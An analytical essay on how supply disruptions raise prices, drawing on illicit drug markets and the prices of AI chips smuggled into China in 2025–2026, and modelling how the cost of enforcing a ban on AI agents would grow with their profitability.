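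Small markets can have bottlenecks. LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. The trade had also depended on concert tours by the Grateful Dead and Phish, where distributors met, and both bands had stopped touring. Even a large market can have a bottleneck in precursor chemicals, because competing producers may all buy from the same few companies. Those companies have legal businesses to protect, so a government can threaten them more easily than it can threaten a hidden laboratory.

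Suppliers eventually adapt even to these measures. Dasgupta says China's 2018 ban on fentanyl production created an opportunity for production to move to Mexico. Singer expects precursor sellers in India and elsewhere to replace those in China. He also warns that drug makers can switch to nitazenes, another family of powerful opioids made from different chemicals.

### Shortages, spending and violence

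A short disruption may increase spending on drugs even if a permanent price rise would reduce it, because users need time to cut down. Researchers estimated that the elasticity of demand for opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 was −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. With those elasticities, a 50 percent price rise would increase total spending by 23 percent at first, but reduce it by 14 percent if it lasted. Some shortages also make users search longer for a seller, which discourages use without giving dealers more money.

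When buyers spend more, traffickers have more to fight over. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, tested this with the cocaine trade between Colombia and Mexico. Colombia had shifted its effort from destroying coca plants towards seizing cocaine and attacking laboratories. Seizures varied from month to month for reasons largely unrelated to violence in Mexico, so the researchers could check whether killings there rose when less cocaine arrived.

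They found that cocaine seizures in Colombia increased violence in Mexico. The effect was greater near crossings into the United States and where several cartels competed, as one would expect if the cartels were fighting over more valuable cocaine. They attribute less than half of the rise in Mexican killings between 2006 and 2010 to the resulting shortage.

Ordinary seizures can therefore matter for a few weeks or months, even though suppliers replace the cocaine and the long-run price hardly changes. This may help explain why, as Mejía noted in 2014, studies found that enforcement increased violence but barely affected prices. A study of annual prices could miss a series of brief shortages, each long enough to set off violence. Enforcement can also cause some of the harm of scarcity without a lasting fall in consumption.

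### Do these cases overstate what policy can do?

Researchers choose to study these disruptions because supply fell, so their findings overstate what a government can expect from trying to cause one. Suppose governments attempt 20 operations, each with a one in ten chance of halving consumption for a year and no effect otherwise. On average, two will succeed. Someone who studies only those two will conclude that such operations halve consumption, but the average attempt reduces it by only 5 percent.

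Nobody has a complete list of attempts to disrupt supply, but some are known to have had disappointing results. *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026) notes that earlier controls on precursors often had only short-lived effects. Filter gives the example of carfentanil, a stronger relative of fentanyl that China restricted in 2017. American overdose deaths fell slightly in 2018 and rose again in 2019.

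Luck also contributed to several successes. The American heroin shortage of the early 1970s followed a Turkish ban on opium, a drought and the break-up of the "French Connection" smuggling network. Caulkins and Reuter say that a police force can more or less increase arrests by hiring more officers, but cannot produce a market disruption at will. They found no serious estimates of the cost of producing one, so nobody can compare these operations with treatment or ordinary policing in lives saved per dollar.

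Foreign governments also often control the critical input. China reports no fentanyl abuse problem, and in Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs*, Reuter described a fundamental asymmetry between Chinese and American interests. American officials can ask China to impose controls, but China can relax them when relations deteriorate.

Selection can also hide successes. Most price records are annual and leave out purity, so brief shortages don't show up in them, and a disruption that stops a new drug from spreading may leave no large market to study. Caulkins and Reuter point to four cases in which a drug's spread levelled off around the time of a disruption: American heroin in the 1970s, American cocaine in 1989–90, Australian heroin in 2001 and, with weaker evidence, British heroin after the first Taliban ban. If the shortages caused those changes, they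 did far more good than their effect on prices suggests. But drug epidemics also end on their own, and governments are most likely to try something drastic when a drug problem is growing fast.

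## Observed prices of smuggled AI chips

Enforcement may be able to make advanced AI chips scarce because very few companies can produce them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers. The markup those buyers pay over the American price is the closest thing to an observed risk premium on AI hardware. In mid-2025 a smuggled server cost about 50 percent more than a legal one. By November 2026 sellers in China were asking five or six times the American price, though the smugglers' risk probably explains only part of that increase.

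### What the rules restrict

The restricted chips do the calculations that train and run AI systems. The American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after ones, which usually come in servers that hold eight. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, dates the first broad controls to October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips with certain characteristics. The department tightened the rules a year later.

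Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with these limits. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 the department also began to require a licence for the H20 and for AMD's rival chip, the MI308. It eased the H20 rule in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

Much the same happened with the more powerful H200. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that President Trump gave Nvidia permission in December 2025 to ship H200s to approved Chinese customers, and that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a few. The American government formally allowed these sales in January 2026, with a surcharge. But Chinese customs officers had orders to stop the chips at the border, and months later the Commerce Secretary confirmed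 that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The newer B200 and B300 remained off limits throughout.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy these advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Nvidia had already begun to limit the practice. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company told data centre operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms under new contracts.

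Selling a smuggled chip is legal inside China, so the legal risk falls mainly on the people who divert chips from lawful trade elsewhere. Unlike a cocaine dealer in Chicago, a trader in Shenzhen who sells a restricted server does not need a higher price to compensate for the risk of prison.

### Prices from mid-2025 to December 2026

The earliest price in the series is from July 2025, when servers with eight B200 chips sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, a markup of 50 percent, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Markups varied between deals. In Epoch AI's database of alleged smuggling, one broker sold chips with a manufacturer's price of $180 million for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent, and another sold $50 million worth for $103 million, a markup of more than 100 percent.

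The two main sources for prices of the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in September 2025, are Reuters and the *Financial Times*. *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report from April 2026, put the price of a server in China at about 7 million yuan. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the report, gives late-2025 prices of 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in America, and an American price of $550,000 in April. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, the *Financial Times* found in June that the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan, but it put the American price at only about $400,000.

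Prices then rose much faster. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a price of $2.8 million on November 9, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million on November 26. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) cited a price of $3 million from the *South China Morning Post*.

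| Date | Server | Price in China | American price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 | 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about $550,000 | $400,000–500,000 | 10–38% |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1.02 million | $400,000–550,000 | 86–156% |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 100–175% |
| November 9, 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $400,000–550,000 | 410–600% |
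| November 26, 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | $400,000–550,000 | up to 520–750% |
| December 3, 2026 | B300 | $3 million | $400,000–550,000 | 445–650% |

The lower American price for the B300 comes from the *Financial Times* and the higher one from Reuters. The American price for the B200 is the Chinese price with the reported markup removed. The autumn rows assume that American prices had not changed since the spring. Ferreira puts the Chinese price at five to six times the American one, which fits Reuters' figure better.

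The disagreement over the American price matters most in late 2025. If a B300 server cost $500,000 in the United States, the premium was 10 percent, which would hardly cover shipping and import tax, let alone compensate for the risk of prison. If it cost $400,000, the premium was $150,000, about the same as on a B200 a few months earlier. By April, the main finding is the same whichever American price is used. Over the winter, the Chinese price rose by 75 percent in yuan, while Reuters' American price rose by 10 percent, so a worldwide increase in the cost of servers explains only a small part of the change.

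The autumn figures are a less reliable measure of what smugglers need to be paid, because they are asking prices and some sellers may have had nothing to deliver. Ferreira found B300 servers openly for sale, but 方 reports that a reseller in Shenzhen said they had sold out and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to take older chips.

Less powerful hardware also became more expensive. Between late 2025 and mid-2026 the price of a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card popular with start-ups, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026.

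### Telling a risk premium from a shortage

If the markup is a risk premium, anyone willing to pay it can buy, and it lasts as long as the risk does. If the markup comes from a shortage, the price depends on how much the keenest buyers will pay for a limited number of servers. Sellers with stock then earn more than they need to make smuggling worth the risk, and the price falls when new supplies arrive, even if smuggling is just as dangerous as before.

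If smugglers can bring in more servers at the same cost and risk per server, extra demand increases the number sold without changing the price. Otherwise, extra demand raises the price.

By these tests, the markup in mid-2025 looks mostly like a risk premium. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a copy of a *Financial Times* report, quotes a distributor as saying "There's no shortage." Buyers still paid 50 percent extra, so the markup must largely have covered costs, including the ordinary costs and profits of several middlemen.

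The price equation of Becker and colleagues gives an idea of what those costs might have been. For a server that costs $300,000 legally and $450,000 in China, the markup is $150,000. If smugglers lost a quarter of their shipments, they would lose one server for every three they delivered, and replacing the lost servers would add $100,000 to the cost of each one delivered. That would leave $50,000 of the markup for avoidance spending, punishment and middlemen. If they lost only a tenth, replacement would add $33,000 and leave $117,000. Nobody has published the share actually lost. But seizures plainly cost chip smugglers more, relative to the final price, than they cost cocaine exporters.

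Sellers had run out of the most popular server in December 2026, which suggests a shortage. The doubling of prices in the spring is harder to classify because three things happened within a few months.

#### Prosecutions

On March 19, 2026, American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse him and two others of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion to Chinese buyers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) calls the arrest the turning point for prices. Reuters' sources also said scarcity followed the arrest.

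The arrest may have raised prices by frightening other smugglers into demanding more money, which would be a risk premium in the strict sense. It may also have raised them by removing a very large supplier. On Epoch AI's figures, the alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for half of the smuggled processing power in publicly known cases up to the end of 2025. Losing it would resemble the closure of the two American chemical companies in 1995, which tripled the price of methamphetamine for a few months. The effect of fear should last as long as prosecutors keep bringing cases, but other smugglers could eventually replace the lost supply.

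Prices had begun to climb in early 2026, before the arrest, so that one prosecution cannot explain the whole increase. Enforcement could still be the cause, because American enforcement had already become stricter at the end of 2025.

#### Demand

Chinese AI companies also wanted more chips. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that their models processed up to six or seven times as much text in February and March 2026 as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Reuters cited.

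Rents roughly indicate what a server was worth to its users. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, a server bought for 7 million yuan would pay for itself in about three years, before electricity and staff costs. One bought for 4 million yuan the previous winter would take less than two years. Buyers therefore had a commercial reason to keep paying as the price rose.

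Rental prices also suggest that smuggled chips were once plentiful. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* finding that Chinese data centres charged less than American ones for access to restricted Nvidia chips. By mid-2026, Chinese rental prices matched or exceeded American ones. Rental prices cover buildings, power and staff as well as chips, so the earlier discount does not prove that smuggled chips cost less than legal ones, but it makes a large risk premium at the time unlikely.

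#### China's customs freeze

The Chinese government caused part of the shortage. If its customs service had let the H200s in, companies could have bought a powerful chip legally, and fewer would have needed a smuggled B300. Demand for smuggled chips followed this pattern in 2025. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months while the United States was blocking the H20, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the block ended.

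The part of the premium that comes from the customs freeze does not reflect American enforcement. Beijing could remove that part by opening the border, without changing the risks smugglers face.

The tripling of A100 prices fits all three explanations, because buyers turn to old servers when new ones are scarce, whatever the cause. The owners of servers already in China gained from the increase without taking any new risk, much as the dealers with sheltered selling sites profited in Caulkins and colleagues' example.

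#### The November rule on renting

The November 2026 rule comes closer to isolating one cause, because it removed a legal substitute without directly changing the risks of smuggling. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Rents dipped in Asian data centres outside China. In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. Inside China, rents rose by nearly 10 percent from mid-November.

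The same chip thus became cheaper to rent outside China and more expensive to rent inside it. This looks like the result of customers moving from foreign data centres to the limited number of chips already in China. A worldwide shortage cannot explain the change, and a risk premium is unlikely to be the cause.

But the rule cannot explain the much larger jump from $1.1 million to $2.8 million, which came before it. Downing notes that by then Chinese companies were running short of both chips to rent abroad and the weaker cards they could legally buy. Nvidia also began limiting its partners' Chinese business around that time.

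Thousands of unwanted B300s in Asia are a cheap source of supply for smugglers, and the price gap is more than $2 million a server. If smugglers can move more servers in response, the premium should shrink over the next few months even while prosecutions continue. Whatever premium remains will be a better estimate of how much smugglers charge for risk.

### How much smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025, and it gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI processing power and 3 percent of the world's.

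The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts from chips that went missing outside China. Court cases and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. The researchers reduced this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to include undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

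The second method starts from the market inside China. The researchers estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each typically selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
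|---|---|---|
| Missing chips outside China | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sellers inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. If that share is 10 percent, the known total is multiplied by ten, and if it is 80 percent, by only 1.25. Epoch AI based its middle value for the share on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no such estimate exists for chips. Two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, make up about 90 percent of the known total, and neither allegation had been proved when Epoch AI published its study.

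Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled its own count of sellers on the think tank's method, so any mistake in that method would affect all three estimates.

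Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap could arise if traders hide the destination when goods leave Malaysia but declare the goods on arrival in China. They can declare the chips there because, according to DIGITIMES, Chinese regulations allow the imports if importers clear customs and pay tax.

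The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 190,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $17,000 each, the average manufacturers' price in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. That quantity, from a single country, is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Two countries' records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as different ways of classifying goods or of recording shipments that pass through a third port, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

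Epoch AI's median estimates put the number of smuggled chips at 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of 66 percent. Their total processing power grew faster, tripling from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are much more powerful.

### The enforcement budget

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls. Congress recently gave it an extra $44 million to fight illegal technology exports, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

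At $17,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips smuggled in 2025 were worth about $8 billion, with a range of $3 billion to $21 billion. The bureau's requested budget is about 6 percent of that $8 billion, and it also has to fund work on Russia, Iran and every other controlled technology. A 50 percent markup on $8 billion of chips is $4 billion, roughly nine times the requested budget. Most of that markup may not be profit, since it also covers lost shipments and other costs, but smugglers can draw on it to pay people to break the rules.

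Whether enforcement intensity is rising depends on whether it is measured per chip or per unit of processing power. Twice as many officials would more than keep up with a 66 percent increase in the number of chips, but not with a threefold increase in processing power. If the danger comes from processing power, officials could fall behind even as each chip became riskier to smuggle.

Over 12 months, the bureau announced nearly $420 million in fines and forfeitures for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. At most $73 million of that was for smuggled chips, which is less than 1 percent of the estimated value of the trade. Applied Materials, which had shipped chip-making equipment, accounted for $252 million, and Cadence, which sells chip-design technology, for $95 million. Most investigations take years, so penalties for smuggling in 2025 may still come.

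A small enforcement budget can still achieve a lot when the goods pass through large legal companies. Supermicro's shares fell by 33 percent on the day prosecutors published their charges, erasing more than $6 billion of its market value, although they had not charged the company itself. Such a loss gives every server maker a reason to check its customers. In another case, prosecutors say that three people tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, but a supplier's own compliance checks, which cost the government almost nothing, stopped the order.

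### Why a full ban could have a different premium

The American controls stop one country's buyers from getting goods that are legal almost everywhere else. Chip smugglers can buy from a very large legal market and need to divert only a few percent of its supply. If governments banned the chips everywhere, smugglers would have to steal them, make them in secret or buy them from people also breaking the law. The premium would probably be higher, and there would be no legal price to measure it against.

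The controls also don't cover the later stages of the supply chain. Street dealers' risks account for much of the retail price of cocaine, but a Chinese data centre can install a smuggled server and rent it out without breaking Chinese law. However, Nvidia refuses to service or repair diverted systems, and many Chinese companies avoid owning them directly for fear of American sanctions. These drawbacks make a smuggled server worth less than a legal one, so the price gap understates the full burden on the buyer.

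Legal alternatives also limit the premium on smuggled chips. As long as Chinese companies could rent B300s in Malaysia or Singapore, few had reason to pay several times the normal price to own one. The low premiums of 2025 therefore reflect how easily companies could rent instead, as well as the modest risk to smugglers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so it understates how much restricted hardware Chinese companies were using.

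Chinese-made chips are another alternative, but a limited one for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI processing power as Nvidia in 2026. China has nevertheless barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers, according to 方. Demand for smuggled chips may therefore be more elastic over several years than it was in autumn 2026.

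Buyers also have to consider that the rules may change. Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of B300-generation chips to China in two or three years, once newer hardware is available. The resale value of a server bought for $3 million could then collapse, so the buyer has to earn the money back quickly. A company's willingness to pay that much is good evidence of how valuable the chips are to it now, but it is a poor guide to what smugglers would charge under a ban that everyone expected to last.

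## How enforcement cost would grow with the profit from banned AI agents

In spring 2026, Chinese companies paid about twice the American price for restricted servers because of what they could earn with them. Anyone tempted to run banned AI agents would likewise consider the earnings, and the government would have to make the risk outweigh those earnings. How quickly enforcement costs would grow with profits depends mainly on how much extra spending improves detection. If the agents became 100 times as profitable, the government might need to spend 27 times as much or 10,000 times as much, and neither figure requires an absurd assumption.

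### The chance of capture that deters an operator

Nobody has published an estimate of these costs. The calculation here is original and uses invented numbers, but it starts from the break-even condition of Becker and colleagues. It solves that condition in reverse to find the risk that would cancel out a given level of earnings.

Take one agent running for one month as the unit, and let its earnings, *v*, replace the price. With *c*, *A*, *F* and *p* again standing for the running cost, avoidance spending, penalty and probability of capture, the operator's expected profit is

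(1 − *p*)*v* − *c* − *A* − *pF*.

This falls to zero when the probability of capture is

*p* = (*v* − *c* − *A*)/(*v* + *F*),

or, in terms of the odds of being caught,

*θ* = (*v* − *c* − *A*)/(*c* + *A* + *F*).

The table sets *c* + *A* at 1 and *F* at 10. If one unit of money is $1,000, the agent costs $1,000 a month to run in secret and the penalty is $10,000 for each month of operation.

| Earnings, *v* | Profit if never caught | Odds needed | Capture probability needed |
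|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 101 | 100 | 9.1 | 90% |

The required odds of capture rise in proportion to the profit, a hundredfold from the first row to the last. The probability rises only elevenfold because it can't exceed 100 percent, so the last row looks easier than it is. In the first row, obeying the ban remains more profitable than breaking it even if 11 in 12 operators escape each month, but in the last row only one in ten can escape. Even the first row is demanding, since a monthly risk of 8 percent adds up to a 65 percent chance of capture within a year.

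The formula assumes that an operator who is caught loses the month's earnings. An operator who has already spent the money or moved it abroad does not lose it, so the required probability becomes (*v* − *c* − *A*)/*F*. That is 10 percent when *v* is 2 and 100 percent when *v* is 11. When *v* is above 11, even certain capture would not deter the operator, because the penalty is smaller than the profit.

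### Why penalties may not keep up with earnings

The required probability approaches 100 percent because the penalty stays at 10 while earnings grow. A government could instead set the penalty at a multiple of earnings, *F* = *kv*. The required probability is then (*v* − *c* − *A*)/[(1 + *k*)*v*], which levels off at 1/(1 + *k*) as earnings grow.

| Earnings, *v* | Penalty fixed at 10 | Penalty equal to earnings | Penalty nine times earnings |
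|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 25% | 5% |
| 11 | 48% | 45% | 9% |
| 101 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% | 10% |

In theory, heavy penalties would largely stop enforcement costs from rising with profit. With a penalty of nine times earnings, the authorities would never have to catch more than one operator in ten each month, however lucrative the agents became, and enforcement would cost almost the same at *v* = 101 as at *v* = 11.

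In practice, operators can't pay more than they own. If the fine is nine times earnings, an operator with assets of 99 can pay it in full when *v* is 11. When *v* is 101, the fine is 909 but the court can collect only 99, so the required probability rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. Becker and colleagues add that fines seldom rise in proportion to the quantity produced, and that they usually rise sharply for repeat offenders.

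Operators could also deliberately keep few assets. A company that rents its chips and pays out its profits every month has almost nothing for a court to take, so its owners would lose little under the "corporate death penalty" in Sanders and Casar's bill. An established company such as Supermicro, whose shares plunged when prosecutors charged its co-founder, has much more to lose. The limit on penalties therefore matters most for small, new and anonymous operators.

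Prison can punish people who have no money to pay a fine, but the bill's maximum sentence is 20 years whether an operation makes $1 million or $1 billion. Suppose an illegal operation needs ten skilled people, and each would accept a 10 percent chance of a long sentence for $5 million. Hiring them would cost $50 million, which is more than an operation that earns $20 million can afford but only 5 percent of revenue for one that earns $1 billion. Some people would refuse any amount, which would make staff harder to find, but the operation needs only ten who would accept.

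### How spending turns into detection

A government cannot be sure how many captures its spending on inspectors, informants and monitoring equipment will produce. Three simple assumptions about this relationship give very different costs. The table shows spending as a multiple of what is needed when the profit is 1, with the penalty again fixed at 10.

| Profit if never caught | Each unit of spending removes a constant share of remaining escapes | Odds rise in proportion to spending | Odds rise with the square root of spending |
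|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first assumption fits a series of independent inspections. If each round finds a tenth of the operators that earlier rounds missed, one round is enough to deter an operator with a profit of 1, and about 22 rounds deter one with a profit of 100. The chance of escape shrinks exponentially, so spending rises with the logarithm of 1 + *θ*. Spending therefore grows more and more slowly as profit rises, and raising the profit from 100 to 10,000 would only triple it.

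Real inspections are unlikely to stay independent for long, because the operators who survive ten rounds are probably the best hidden. If inspectors can't find a fifth of operators, the capture probability can't exceed 80 percent and the odds of capture can't exceed 4. With a penalty of 10, no level of spending would deter an operator whose profit is above 44. The government would then need a new method of detection or a heavier penalty that operators could pay.

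Under the second assumption, costs grow in proportion to the profit. Under the third, the government must spend four times as much to double the odds, as in the earlier example of Becker and colleagues' formula, where suppliers responded to more enforcement by hiding better.

### When operators pay more to hide

The square-root column overstates the difficulty of enforcement in one respect, because it includes the effect of better hiding on detection but leaves out what the operator spends on hiding. That spending reduces the profit, so a lower chance of capture is enough to eliminate the rest.

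To include both effects, let the odds equal *E*/*A*, where *E* is enforcement intensity, and let operators choose the avoidance spending that suits them best. The operator then breaks even with earnings of

*c* + *A* + *E* + *E*(*c* + *F*)/*A*.

The cheapest choice of *A* is the square root of *E*(*c* + *F*). Putting this back into the expression and solving for the enforcement that makes earnings of *v* worthless gives

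*E* = (√(*v* + *F*) − √(*c* + *F*))².

With a running cost of 1 and a penalty of 10, the results are as follows.

| Earnings, *v* | Avoidance spending | Capture probability needed | Enforcement intensity needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 1 |
| 11 | 4.2 | 28% | 74 |
| 101 | 24 | 69% | 2,400 |

An operator who earns 101 would spend 24 on hiding, so a capture probability of 69 percent, rather than 90 percent, would be enough to deter them. Enforcement still has to grow 2,400-fold for a hundredfold increase in profit, but the growth then slows. Enforcement rises 180-fold as profit goes from 100 to 10,000, and roughly in proportion to profit after that, because hiding from such heavy enforcement uses up most of what the agents earn.

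This result assumes that better hiding always costs more. A cheap trick that worked for everyone would be worse for the government, and it would mainly protect the most profitable operators. Suppose paying an extra 1 per month cuts the odds of capture by nine-tenths. An operator with earnings of 2 wouldn't pay, since that would take its whole profit. An operator with earnings of 101 would, and if the odds of capture rise in proportion to the government's spending, the government would have to spend about nine times as much as before to deter that operator.

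#### Do costs always grow faster than profits?

Trade economists have long observed that the wider the price gap a barrier creates, the more people gain by getting round it. Some go further and argue that the cost of enforcing controls on AI chips therefore grows nonlinearly with the size of the restriction, because enforcers must spend more to counter the incentives that the controls themselves create.

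The observation about incentives is sound, and the profit *v* − *c* − *A* corresponds to the price gap in the formula. But the conclusion about costs needs a further assumption. The odds required for deterrence rise linearly with the profit, so any nonlinearity in the cost must come from penalties or detection. The cost grows more slowly than the profit if inspections are independent, rising 27-fold for a hundredfold increase in profit, but faster than the profit if operators adapt.

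Examples such as Prohibition show that big profits attract people who will break the law, but they don't show how many more enforcement agents the government would have needed to stop them. To test the claim, researchers would have to know what share of violations the authorities caught at several levels of spending, preferably while the profit also varied. The premium on smuggled chips has risen more than tenfold since mid-2025, so researchers already have a case in which the profit varied, but they still lack the share of smuggled chips that officials intercept.

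Enforcement costs would probably still grow faster than profits over at least part of the range, because operators with more to gain can afford better concealment and inspectors usually catch the easiest violations first. But the 10,000-fold figure holds only if detection gets steadily worse while hiding costs the operator nothing, which is hard to believe.

### Operators who earn different amounts

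So far every operator has earned the same. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 potential operators could earn 2, nine could earn 11 and one could earn 101. A capture probability of 8 percent deters the first 90, and 48 percent also deters the next nine, but deterring the last takes 90 percent. If the odds of capture rise in proportion to spending, a government that watches everybody equally must spend ten times as much to deter all 100 as to deter 99.

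Whether stopping the last operator is worth the expense depends on how much harm that operator could do. Stopping 99 percent of a drug trade would be an extraordinary success, but a ban that stopped 99 percent of AI agent operators would still have failed if it was meant to prevent a catastrophe that any one of them could cause.

Enforcers would save a lot of money if they knew who stood to earn the most from banned AI agents. Suppose there are 90 low earners, 9 middle earners and 1 top earner, and that watching each one closely enough costs 1, 10 and 100 respectively. Watching all 100 as closely as the top earner would cost 10,000, while matching the effort to the earnings would cost 280.

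That advice is nearly the opposite of what Becker and colleagues propose for drugs, which is to concentrate on marginal suppliers. Their rule suits a good whose units all do similar harm, because the aim is then to reduce the total quantity. If the most profitable agents are also the most capable and dangerous, driving out marginal operators would remove the least dangerous agents.

A ban would also change who runs the agents. Most American brewers and distillers left the trade when Prohibition began, and Becker and colleagues note that the companies that replaced them were better at evading or bribing the police. In a legal market, the new companies would have had higher costs than the old ones, since otherwise they would already have dominated it. The same selection among AI operators would leave fewer operators, who would be less efficient but harder to catch. Detection rates estimated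 from today's law-abiding companies would then be too high.

### Scarcity makes the remaining agents more valuable

A ban that cuts supply raises the earnings of anyone who defies it, because buyers compete for what is left. The increase depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity has a constant size *e*, cutting supply to a fraction *q* of its old level multiplies the price by *q*^(−1/*e*).

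In this simplified example, the agents' services sell at their cost of 1 before the ban, the ban removes 90 percent of supply, and hiding costs operators nothing. The table shows the new price and the probability of capture needed to keep new operators from replacing the lost supply when the penalty is 10.

| Price elasticity of demand | Price after losing 90% of supply | Capture probability needed | Spending if odds rise in proportion to it, relative to the last row |
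|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 | 90% | 46 |
| −1 | 10 | 45% | 4.2 |
| −1.5 | 4.6 | 25% | 1.7 |
| −2 | 3.2 | 16% | 1 |

The same 90 percent reduction costs 46 times as much at an elasticity of −0.5 as at −2. If the odds of capture rise only with the square root of spending, the ratio is about 2,100. A fixed level of enforcement also removes a smaller share of sales when demand is less elastic. In this example, a capture probability of 50 percent raises the price to 12, which removes 71 percent of sales at an elasticity of −0.5 and more than 99 percent at −2.

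A price of 100 times the old one is probably unrealistic, since constant elasticity implies that some buyers will pay any price. Most tasks have a permitted alternative, such as a human worker or a less autonomous AI system, and no sensible buyer would pay much more for a banned agent than for an alternative that does the job as well. If a substitute costs 5, the price of the banned service can't rise far above 5, and a capture probability of 27 percent is enough. If the substitute's price falls to 3, a probability of 15 percent is enough.

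A government could reduce its enforcement costs by making permitted systems better or cheaper. This resembles Becker and colleagues' case for persuading people not to want a drug, which also lowers the reward for supplying it. Improving permitted systems would help less against an operator who uses banned agents for something no permitted system can do, or who keeps them for private use such as financial trading, because no market price limits that operator's earnings.

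### How buyers of AI services respond to price

Nobody has measured the demand for banned agents, but businesses buy large quantities of legal AI services. They usually pay by the token, a short fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The evidence on how they respond to price is recent and mixed, partly because some studies measure demand for a single product and others for AI services as a whole.

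#### Demand for a single product

The most careful estimate is from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which is based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Anyone may host an open-source model, so several companies often sell access to the same one at different prices. The researchers compared these hosts' daily sales, adjusting for their speed, lasting differences between them and each model's popularity on each day. A simple comparison of prices and sales across models would mislead, because the best models tend to be both expensive and popular.

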